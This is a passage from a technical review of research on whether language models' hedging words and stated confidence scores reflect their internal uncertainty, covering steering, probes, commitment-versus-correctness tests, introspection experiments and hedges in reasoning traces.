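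The two sets are further apart than the words "hedged" and "unhedged" suggest. In the main experiments, $U$ contained questions with an average doubt of at least 0.9 and $C$ those with at most 0.05. An example in the judge's instructions that begins "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" has a doubt score of only 0.4, while a reply of "I don't know" scores 1. $U$ therefore probably consists mostly of questions that the model declined to answer, which would mean the direction runs from unhedged answers to refusals, with ordinary hedges somewhere between.

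Ji and colleagues also write that a single direction governs expressed doubt. Their experiments show that moving along this direction can change expressed doubt, but other directions might do the same. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found three directions in Qwen3 1.7B that were between 50° and 81° apart and each made the model open with a refusal phrase. *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components* (2025) likewise divides the representation of assertive language into two parts.

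### Expressed doubt against semantic entropy

Before any steering, expressed doubt followed semantic entropy only loosely, and the match varied greatly between datasets.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The values are correlations across questions. They look worst on PopQA, at least partly because of refusals. Consistent refusals have an entropy of 0, the artefact mentioned earlier, and a doubt score of 1, so they count as severe mismatches. Llama consistently refused 31.0% of PopQA questions and 1.4% of TriviaQA questions.

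Questions that the model always refuses can hide a real relationship between entropy and doubt when they make up 31% of the total. Suppose both measures run from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 on the other 69%, where entropy averages 0.5, doubt averages 0.3, and both have a standard deviation of 0.3. Adding the refused questions, with an entropy of 0 and a doubt of 1, changes the overall correlation to about −0.3. The correlation of 0.05 on PopQA is therefore weak evidence that Llama's hedges don't track its uncertainty. The 0.38 on NQ-Open is more informative because Llama consistently refused only 3.2% of those questions.

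Ji and colleagues then tested whether the mismatch helps to detect false answers. High entropy with little expressed doubt should be a warning sign, so they fitted a logistic regression using both measures. Adding expressed doubt to entropy raised the AUROC in all nine combinations of the three smaller models and three datasets, by 0.055 on average. The average gain over the better of the two signals alone was only 0.018.

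Refusals probably contribute to this result too. The researchers count a refusal as not false, so a measure of expressed doubt can improve detection just by recognising questions that the model will decline. For all three models, the gain over entropy alone was largest on PopQA, where refusals are most common. For Qwen2.5, it was 0.22 on PopQA and 0.03 on TriviaQA.

Sampling ten answers per question takes a lot of compute, so they also trained probes to predict both quantities from the question's last token. On Llama, detection with the predicted values had an AUROC of 0.74 on TriviaQA, 0.57 on NQ-Open and 0.75 on PopQA, compared with 0.80, 0.66 and 0.76 with the sampled values. The probes can flag a risky question before the model starts to answer, but on NQ-Open they were only a little better than guessing.

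### Steering doubt to match entropy

The correction applies only to answers that the detector flags as likely to be false. For each one, the strength of the steering is the gap between semantic entropy and expressed doubt:

$$\alpha(x) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{H(x)}{\ln N} - d(x),\; 0,\; \alpha_{\max}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the semantic entropy of $N$ sampled answers, $d$ is expressed doubt, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and $\alpha_{\max}$. Dividing by $\ln N$, the largest possible entropy, puts entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier film example, the entropy of 0.90 becomes 0.90/2.30, or 0.39. If the model's expressed doubt is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.29. If expressed doubt is above 0.39, $\alpha$ is 0. The method can only add doubt, so it can't correct a model that hedges too much.

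The table shows how the answers changed, averaged over the three datasets. Before steering, the models almost never gave a hedged wrong answer. They either asserted something or refused.

| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 0% → 3.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 0% → 6.3% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
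| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 0% → 8.5% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 0% → 3.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

The correlation between doubt and entropy rose in every model, from 0.34 to 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B. Some increase was likely, because the method uses entropy to set the doubt.

Ji and colleagues present the method as a way to add graded hedges instead of making the model abstain. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusals rose by 8.8 percentage points and hedged errors by only 3.4. Refusals also rose more than hedged errors in Mistral, as one would expect if the direction runs towards refusals. In Qwen2.5, hedged errors rose more.

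A control experiment on Llama 3.1 8B makes the benefit look smaller. Random vectors of the same strength, applied to the flagged answers, lowered confident errors from 32.4% to 28.0%, over two-fifths of the reduction achieved with the direction. On TriviaQA, they achieved 3.2 points of the direction's 4.3-point reduction. The direction clearly outperformed random vectors on the other two datasets, where it also raised the correlation with entropy much more.

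Some of the lost correct answers come from errors in measuring entropy. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, Llama named Auroras Encore in all four sampled answers printed in the paper. But the samples added different jockeys and finishing times, so the method grouped them separately and calculated an entropy of 1.83. After steering, the model declined to name the winner, although its original answer was right. It wrote that it had no access to real-time data, but it declined because of the steering.

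Using probes instead of sampled answers weakened the correction. Confident errors in Llama 3.1 8B then fell to 26.8% on average instead of 22.3%.

### Hedging or unfamiliarity

Questions that a model hedges on tend to concern more obscure people, films and places than those it answers flatly. The difference between the average activations for the two groups could therefore represent that the model is about to hedge, that it doesn't recognise a name, or both. Ji and colleagues read the activations before the answer begins, when they are identical whether or not the model goes on to hedge, so comparing hedged and unhedged answers to the same question can't separate these possibilities.

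The steering results don't establish that a direction represents confidence, since a direction for unfamiliarity would probably raise doubt as well. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified some features in Gemma models that respond almost exclusively to known names and others that respond almost exclusively to unknown ones. When a model was asked about an invented athlete, strengthening the feature for known names made it more likely to make up an answer. Changing whether a name seems familiar can thus change how readily a model commits to an answer.

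There is also evidence for a component that concerns wording. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared vectors from different positions in a text and found that the most effective ones came from points where the model was about to produce the target behaviour, such as the last token of a question. The study improved its vectors by subtracting the meaning they shared with the surrounding text, which suggests that a simple difference of averages picks up both kinds of content.

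*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* separates wording from knowledge more directly, in experiments on Qwen3 1.7B. The study trained a probe to distinguish questions the model would refuse from those it would answer wrongly, then added the probe's direction once, at the last token of the prompt. Adding a vector nearly as long as the activation itself made 97% of the wrong answers begin with a refusal phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing any activations produced about the same share of refusals.

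Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct. If the direction represented which facts the model has, the push would probably have changed the correct answers too. The direction seems to control how the reply starts, and what follows depends on whether the model has the fact.

That result applies to a probe's direction, but Ji and colleagues used a difference of averages. In Qwen3 1.7B, the two kinds of direction were 63° apart. The difference of averages also reflected the topic and how recent the events were. Ji and colleagues' direction therefore most likely mixes hedging with unfamiliarity, in unknown proportions.

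Mazzaccara and colleagues interpret their results on Qwen3-4B as confirming a linear dimension of expressed doubt. They used 20 features from their box stories, where the uncertainty comes from missing clues, so unfamiliar names can't explain these features. When they strengthened the features on the probable and improbable events that Lepori and colleagues had used, the model's replies became less certain. The effect was small and leveled off immediately for probable events, but grew with the strength for improbable ones. The features' effect on wording therefore depends on what the sentence is about, which a single control for doubt would not explain.

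### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar studied numerical confidence ratings rather than hedging words in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Their questions came from MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA (built around common misconceptions). One prompt asked only for a solution, another only for a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and a joint prompt asked for both.

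One probe predicted how often the model would solve a question in 50 attempts, from its activations under the solution-only prompt. The other predicted the stated score from activations under the rating-only prompt. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on new questions, and the confidence probe up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The researchers compared the probes' weight vectors using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions:

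$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1 \rVert\, \lVert w_2 \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The paper concludes that the model has good information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states its confidence.

Miao and Ungar also compared two differences of averages, one between questions with high and low stated confidence and one between questions with high and low accuracy. The cosine between these differences reached +0.26 at layer 21 with the rating-only prompt, but fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15, with the joint prompt. They call this the reasoning contamination effect, and suggest that working through a problem disrupts the model's confidence.

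The order of events doesn't fit that theory. The joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the researchers say they used activations from the end of the prompt, when the model had not yet written any reasoning that could contaminate its confidence. Something about the joint prompt changed the relationship between the two directions, perhaps the prospect of having to solve the problem or the different format.

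### The two-stage correction

To change a model's stated confidence, Miao and Ungar first had it rate its confidence on each question under 11 different instructions. Some told the model to assume it was probably wrong, and others told it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25% from those for ratings above 75%, then averaged the differences across questions. Comparing each question with itself removes the influence of topic and difficulty, unlike Ji and colleagues' method. They say it also removes the influence of the instructions, but this can't be right, since the high and low ratings came from different instructions.

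Steering with this vector changed Llama's average stated confidence on MATH from 45% to 18% at a strength of −0.75 and to 86% at +0.75. A vector from MATH also worked on the other datasets, although it moved Qwen2.5's scores much less, and vectors from base models worked on their chat versions. At a strength of 0.75, the added vector is 75% as long as a typical activation, which is a much stronger intervention than the 6% or 15% that Kumaran and colleagues mostly used. The paper reports no comparison with random vectors.

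The correction combines the probe with the steering vector:

1. The accuracy probe estimates the chance that the model will solve the question. A curve fitted to separate questions then calibrates this estimate, and the result $c^{*}$ becomes the target.
2. The researchers try strengths from −2 to 2 on other questions and record the average confidence $f(\alpha)$ that each produces. For a new question, they choose the strength that should produce the target, $\alpha = f^{-1}(c^{*})$.

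With this steering, the model then states its confidence 50 times under the rating-only prompt, and the average is its final score. It solves the problem in a separate run, so the steering can't affect the solution.

| Model | ECE on MATH | Average gap per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 → 0.037 | 0.202 → 0.105 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 → 0.033 | 0.400 → 0.093 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 → 0.107 | 0.369 → 0.118 |

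The paper reports that ECE improved by a factor of 4 to 7, but these figures give factors of 3.4 to 10.6. The last column shows the average gap between a question's stated confidence and the share of attempts that were correct. This gap stayed at about 10 percentage points even where ECE was close to 0.03, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin.

Most of this improvement must come from the probe, which learned from answers already marked right or wrong. A developer could skip the steering and show users the probe's estimate directly, but the paper doesn't test whether that would be better or worse. It also doesn't compare the method with Platt scaling of the original stated scores. The experiment does show that steering can make a model state an externally chosen number fairly precisely.

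### Right angles and correlated readings

A cosine near zero between the probes for accuracy and stated confidence doesn't establish that the model represents the two separately. Whether the probes' readings are correlated depends on how the activations vary as well as on the angle between the probes.

Suppose an activation vector has just two coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. One probe reads the first coordinate, with weights $(1, 0)$, and the other reads the second, with weights $(0, 1)$. The probes are at right angles, yet their readings have a correlation of 0.8. In general, if $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations,

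$$\mathrm{corr} = \frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

Other pairs of probes on the same two coordinates give different combinations:

| Weights of the two probes | Cosine | Correlation of readings |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0.8, −1) | 0.62 | 0 |

A probe's weights also don't always show where a signal is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recordings in which one channel contains the signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second contains only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives both equally large weights, although the second contains no signal. They recommend multiplying the weights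 by the data's covariance matrix to find the pattern that the signal makes in the data. In the two-coordinate example, the patterns for the two perpendicular probes are $(1, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 1)$, with a cosine of 0.98.

Language models show a similar gap between weights and patterns. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to predict whether an activation would lead to a correct answer. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen, whereas the pattern was almost identical to the difference of averages. This may explain why Miao and Ungar found a cosine near zero for probe weights but +0.26 for differences of averages.

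Two random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine below 0.04 is weak evidence about how a model organises its knowledge.

Miao and Ungar recognised that comparing single vectors was not enough, and an appendix to their paper has better evidence. For each quantity, they fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations and fitted another, until they had ten directions. This procedure would expose the correlation in the two-coordinate example. After the first coordinate is removed, the second still predicts 64% of the variance in the first probe's target, so the procedure would select both coordinates. The other probe could not predict its target once both were removed.

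In the real model, removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96 to 99% of its predictive power. Removing a quantity's own ten directions reduced its predictability to about zero, so the procedure had not left out a large part that might be correlated with the other quantity. The strongest correlation between any combination of accuracy directions and any combination of confidence directions was usually between 0.23 and 0.36, and at most 0.40. Each set of directions explained at most 5.6% of the variance in the other quantity, compared with 64% in the example.

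The objection to right angles does not undermine these results, which support the claim that the two signals are mostly separate. The signals still overlap somewhat, since removing the confidence directions reduced the accuracy probe's predictive power by up to 28%. The tests may also understate the overlap, because their accuracy directions explained well under half of the variance in accuracy, less than the main probe did.

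The finding also overlaps with what the outputs already show. If a probe predicts stated confidence well, its readings are close to the stated scores, so they can't track accuracy much better than the scores do. If a model's scores are poorly related to its accuracy, the two probes will be poorly related too. The activations add evidence that information about accuracy is available elsewhere in the model, as work with other correctness probes had also shown.

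### Control and ordinary use

Steering can change how much doubt a model expresses without changing its answer. Ji and colleagues asked Llama which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East River, and it correctly answered the Harlem River. With the steering strength $\alpha$ at 0.70, it wrote that it was not certain about the third river but still named the Harlem. At 1.4, it wrote that it was unable to verify the name, so steering changes only the expressed doubt up to a certain strength.

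The Manhattan example also shows why controlling a model's expressed doubt is not evidence that the model knows how uncertain it is. Llama had the right answer, and the doubt came from the added vector. In the full correction methods, the researchers also supply the link between uncertainty and wording. Ji and colleagues calculate uncertainty from sampled answers or train a probe to predict it, and Miao and Ungar take it from a probe trained on marked solutions. Both methods could work on a model that never connected its own uncertainty to its hedges.

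To test that connection, researchers would need to remove the natural variation along the doubt direction. They could hold the activations at their average value along it for every question, then check whether the model's hedges still followed semantic entropy. Kumaran and colleagues came closer to such a test for confidence scores that the model was asked to give. They swapped naturally occurring activations at the point after an answer where Gemma stores its confidence. Neither steering study ran an equivalent test for hedges, so researchers can use the doubt direction to set a model's tone, but there is no proof yet that the model sets its tone from what it knows.

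## Whether stated confidence reports correctness or readiness to commit

If a model's tone follows an internal signal, that signal could reflect how ready the model is to commit to its answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right. The two usually go together, but they differ when a model would commit to a wrong answer or withhold a right one. In June 2026, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tested whether stated confidence follows commitment or correctness more closely. Its author, Dharshan Kumaran, had also led the study of where Gemma stores its confidence.

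### Answering first and deciding later

The model first answers a multiple-choice question. In a separate prompt that includes its answer, it rates how likely the answer is to be correct, on the ten-class scale from the earlier Gemma experiments. A third prompt repeats the question and answer but not the rating, and the model either gives the answer to a user or abstains, which changes the response to "I don't know". The rating prompt doesn't mention this decision.

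Kumaran tested four models without written reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B) on MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. He also took the token probability of the chosen option and calibrated it on separate questions. For each measure of confidence, he compared how well it predicted the decision and how well it predicted correctness:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

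Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, the median gap was +0.13 for confidence in words and about +0.02 for calibrated token probability. Token probability was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65. Averaging the eight results shows where the difference between the gaps comes from:

| Measure | Predicting correctness | Predicting the decision |
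|---|---|---|
| Confidence in words | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Stated confidence and token probability predict the decision about equally well. Stated confidence has a larger gap mainly because it is worse at detecting errors. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, token probability predicted the decision better (0.84 against 0.71).

Stated confidence has some connection to the decision that token probability lacks. When Kumaran combined the measures in one regression, stated confidence added a good deal of information about the decision but almost none about correctness.

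The decision prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without this warning, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the SimpleQA questions instead of 72%, but the median gap for confidence in words was still +0.16.

### A threshold on a noisy estimate

The gap could also arise if the model has a noisy estimate of whether its answer is right, reports that estimate as its confidence, and commits whenever the estimate is above some threshold. The estimate would predict the decision better than it predicts correctness, because it determines the decision, while an answer above the threshold can still be wrong. The rating would then be only a flawed estimate of correctness.

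To test this, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the truth. He fitted a line that predicts stated confidence from token probability and subtracted the prediction:

$$r = c_{\mathrm{stated}} - (a + b\,c_{\mathrm{token}})$$

The remainder $r$ still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). Kumaran argues that noise would have predicted neither, so the rating must contain a separate component tied to commitment.

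Kumaran's result doesn't require a commitment component if the same noisy estimate produces both the rating and the decision. Suppose the evidence for every answer is worth 0.6, the language model's estimate adds a random error of +0.2 or −0.2, and the model commits when the result is above 0.5. It commits at 0.8 and abstains at 0.4. Subtracting 0.6 from the rating leaves only the error, which predicts every decision but is unrelated to correctness. This is the pattern Kumaran found, though the example has no commitment component. His formal model defines that component as a quantity unrelated to correctness that the language model adds to its evidence before applying the threshold, a definition that noise in a shared estimate also fits.

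The test does rule out noise that arises only while the model is giving its rating, since such noise couldn't affect a decision made in a separate prompt. The part that the rating and the decision share can't come from random sampling either, because these models always chose their most probable token. It must come from something about the question and answer, such as a famous name that makes a wrong option look right. The experiment can't show whether the result is readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about correctness.

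In several combinations, the remainder predicted correctness slightly worse than chance. Kumaran takes this as evidence that the remainder contains no extra information about correctness, but the subtraction alone can produce a below-chance result. If a model gives almost every answer the same score, subtracting the fitted line leaves little except token probability with its sign reversed. When asked to state its confidence as a number on MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 answered 100 more than 98% of the time. The remainder then had AUROCs of 0.215 for correctness and 0.177 for the decision. Token probability had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82, so reversing its sign would give almost the same results, 0.20 and 0.18. A weaker version of this effect probably also lowers the results for confidence stated in words, since many answers share a class.

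### Reasoning models, activations and steering

The gap also appeared in four models that reason in writing before they answer: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 235B in its thinking mode, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b. Across four benchmarks, including the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, it was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of +0.16. Token probability is a less useful comparison for these models because they have often settled on an answer by the end of their reasoning, so the probabilities of the options no longer reflect earlier uncertainty. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them.

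He also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before it saw the decision prompt. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.53. The model therefore seems to form most of its inclination to commit or abstain once it has an answer. The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is less surprising, since the model determines its own decision but not whether its answer is right.

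Kumaran took the vector separating high from low stated confidence, removed the part it shared with the corresponding vector for token probability, and added the rest to Gemma 4's activations as the model decided whether to answer or abstain. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence made it abstain less often, though the effect was smaller, perhaps because the model abstained on only 15% of questions without steering. Steering with the corresponding vector for token probability also changed the decisions. Kumaran compared the steered runs with unsteered runs, not with runs steered by random vectors.

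The steering result suggests that stated confidence and the decision depend on the same internal state. That state could still be an estimate of correctness, because removing the token-probability direction leaves some information about whether the answer is right.

These results are compatible with the earlier work by Kumaran and colleagues, who described Gemma's stored confidence as a rich evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. As evidence of this richness, they showed that the activations explained much more of the stated confidence than token probability did. They did not find that this extra part made the ratings more accurate. A model's confidence can depend on many features of an answer and influence whether the model keeps it, yet still be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

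### What "probably" would have to report

Lin and colleagues define an honest model as one that can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, and that does not misrepresent any internal state. An honest model can therefore be wrong, just as a faithful hedge can. A model fails the definition if its activations contain strong evidence that its answer is wrong but it cannot express doubt, even if it has no aim to deceive.

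The definition doesn't say how to establish that a sentence reports an internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives four criteria for introspective awareness, the ability of a model to describe its internal states from access to them. They can be applied to the film example:

| Criterion | What it requires of "Probably 1987" | How the hedge could fail |
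|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model is fairly confident but not certain | It answers 1987 in only three of ten samples |
| Grounding | The wording would change if the confidence changed | It writes "probably" before every film date |
| Internality | The confidence affects the wording inside the network, not through text the model has written | It wrote "it could be 1989" earlier and infers its doubt from that |
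| Metacognitive representation | The network represents the fact that it is unsure before it writes the hedge | Close competition between years makes "probably" more likely, with no such representation |

Tests of faithful calibration measure only whether a hedging word accurately describes the model's internal state, and the result depends on which state the word is taken to describe. If "probably" tracks the model's readiness to commit to an answer, such as 1987, it may be accurate when read as "I would stand by 1987" but inaccurate when read as "1987 is likely to be right".

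Some evidence suggests that the confidence scores a model gives on request depend on its internal state. Swapping the activations after Gemma's answer changed its score while the text stayed the same. For spontaneous hedges, steering experiments show that adding a vector can change the wording, but they don't show that the model's natural confidence affects it.

A hedge could be useful without meeting the last criterion. For example, a rule inside the network could insert "probably" whenever the probability of the year falls below 0.8. The hedge would be grounded and internal, and could be accurate, but the network would have no representation of being unsure. A reader deciding how far to trust the date doesn't need the network to have that representation. It matters for the stronger claim that the model knows it is uncertain and is reporting that knowledge.

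Asking for a report can also change the state being measured. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) had eight models rate states such as happiness and interest during conversations, and compared the ratings with probe readings of the same states. The ratings were only weakly related to readings from before the question, and more strongly related to readings from just after it. A question about the length of the last reply changed the readings as much as a question about feelings did. The study didn't test confidence, and the Gemma experiments give some reason to think that confidence exists before the request. Even so, the result is a reason to study hedges that models write without being asked how confident they are.

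### Can models detect their own states?

Lindsey tested for introspection by inserting a known state into a model and asking the model about it. He obtained a vector for a concept, such as "dust", by comparing the model's activations for "Tell me about dust" with its average activations for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, added the vector on some trials, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

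Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. The vectors didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model stands by its answer. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model tended to accept it as intended. This suggests the model can use its earlier activations when it judges its own output. Lindsey stresses that failures are the norm, and that he has no direct evidence for the fourth criterion.

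Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that such results show less than they seem to. They re-examined earlier tests in which models learned, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words, before the network had processed them in context, matched or beat the models. When Singh et al. made the labels unrelated to the text's meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

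The same objection applies to hedges, since a model could hedge appropriately by recognising that a type of question is hard, without using its internal confidence in the answer.

Singh and colleagues also added a condition to the injection test in which they prompted the model to be obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could distinguish injections from normal trials, but they often labelled these prompts as injections too. They still couldn't separate the two when "manipulated prompt" was one of the options. The researchers conclude that the models may be detecting that something is unusual, not that someone has altered their activations. This is a fair objection to claims that models detect interventions, but it matters less for hedges, because a model can report that it is unsure without identifying the cause.

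*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) reports a more negative result. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished real changes from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.5007, which is chance. The information was available in the activations, since probes in two of the models detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, and a model trained for the task was almost perfect. Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence separated real changes from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647. An internal change can thus affect a model's stated confidence without affecting its answer. However, the lower confidence may just be a side effect of disrupting the network rather than a report of the disruption.

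In September, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found that models similar in size to Ferrara's performed better. Their prompt contained ten labelled words. They injected a concept at one of the words or at none, without changing the text, and asked the models for that word's label or "none". Three models named the right position on 44 to 66% of injected trials, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. Random vectors of the same length didn't produce this result. The researchers had used separate data to choose the layers, strengths and concepts that worked best, which may explain much of the difference.

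They also found a group of 32 attention heads, about 3 to 4% of the total, that affected whether a model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer that helped select the position. When they reset the 32 heads to their normal activity, the models answered "none" more often, even though the later heads still had information about the position. In reply to the May critique, Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal anomaly does count as introspection under Lindsey's criteria, provided the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change.

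If hedging worked similarly, a model could have information about its uncertainty while a separate mechanism kept it out of the answer. None of these experiments looked for such a mechanism in hedging.

### Reading oneself or judging the question

One way to test whether a model uses its internal state to judge itself is to give the same text to a different model. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes this test for sampling temperature. A model writes a sentence and judges whether its own temperature was high or low, and a second model judges the first model's temperature from the same prompt and sentence. If the first model has access to its internal state, it should be more accurate.

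Such comparisons have given mixed results. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting whether their own answers were right, with or without special training. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used records of their past behaviour to predict how they would behave on new tests. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with the results, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4 when given the same records.

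*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Some of this self-knowledge advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but it also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any. These studies tested predictions and explanations, not spontaneous hedges.

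A test for hedges would need questions on which two models of similar ability are unsure about different things:

| Question | Model A's sampling consistency | Model B's sampling consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Release year of film 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Release year of film 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The two questions are equally hard on average. If model A only judges how hard a question looks, it should hedge about equally on both. If it reads its own state, it should hedge on film 2 and not on film 1. Researchers would collect many such pairs and measure how well A's hedges track A's consistency. They would then show model B the same questions with A's answers, remove the hedges, and ask B to predict how consistent A is. The advantage of self-access is

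$$\mathrm{corr}(\text{A's decisiveness},\, k_A) - \mathrm{corr}(\text{B's prediction},\, k_A)$$

where $k_A$ is A's sampling consistency. If A's hedges reflect only the apparent difficulty of the question, this should be close to zero or negative. B should also see examples of A's past answers, so that it can learn which subjects A knows well.

Even a clear advantage would not show what A's hedges depend on, since they might depend only on whether the film's name is familiar. As with probes, comparing different answers to the same question would rule this out. If the hedges depend on A's confidence in each year, A should hedge more on "1989", which it gives in three samples out of ten, than on "1987", which it gives in six.

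## Hedging words in reasoning traces

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as the reasoning trace, is often full of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "hmm". In the film example, the trace might be "Maybe 1987. Wait, that could be the sequel", and the answer might then be "1987" with no hedge.

A hedge in a reasoning trace differs from a hedge in an answer because the model is still working on the problem when it writes the trace. Every later token depends on the text so far, so writing "wait" can lead the model to check a step and change its answer. The word can also be a pattern the model learned from its training examples. Users often can't see these hedges. For example, three commercial models tested in *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, returned only summaries of their traces.

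### Which words express doubt, and what they do

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to find expressions of uncertainty in mathematical reasoning by four open models, and counted the accompanying words. "Wait" was the most frequent at 73.0%, followed by "maybe" (32.9%), "actually" (12.4%), "check" (10.5%) and "hmm" (8.3%). These counts show which words tend to appear in doubtful passages, but not how often "wait" signals doubt. A model can also write "Wait, that's interesting" and carry on, as in an example from *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026).

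To test whether hedging words affect the reasoning, Kim and colleagues took wrong solutions from two Qwen3 base models, cut them off at various points and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" About 15% of the solutions then reached the right answer, although the phrase didn't identify the error. Solutions that were cut off late and continued without the phrase almost never reached the right answer.

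The words can therefore affect the computation. But the researchers inserted the expression of doubt themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a "wait" that the model produces on its own reflects its confidence. They also inserted the phrase only into wrong solutions, where changing the answer can't do any harm. In a correct solution, the same phrase might make a model abandon the right answer.

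Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 800 of the models' own correct solutions, written without any expression of doubt. The score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 2024 fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. They conclude that voicing doubt is a linguistic habit that a model can quickly gain or lose, and that it matters for reasoning. They don't report a comparison with fine-tuning on 800 ordinary solutions, so some of the drop may come from the fine-tuning itself.

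The doubts are often misplaced. When a model's reasoning expressed doubt about work with no visible error, the work was wrong in 24.4% of cases, averaged over four models, with a range from 15.8% for Qwen3 14B to 37.3% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The doubts are a useful warning only if reasoning at that stage is wrong less often overall, for example 10% of the time.

### A ratio of doubts to checks

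Pandey and colleagues start from the idea that a doubt matters less if the model goes on to check it. For a trace $T$ with $h(T)$ hedges and $v(T)$ words for checking, such as "verify", they compute the hedge-to-verify ratio:

$$\mathrm{HVR}(T) = \frac{h(T)}{v(T)+1}$$

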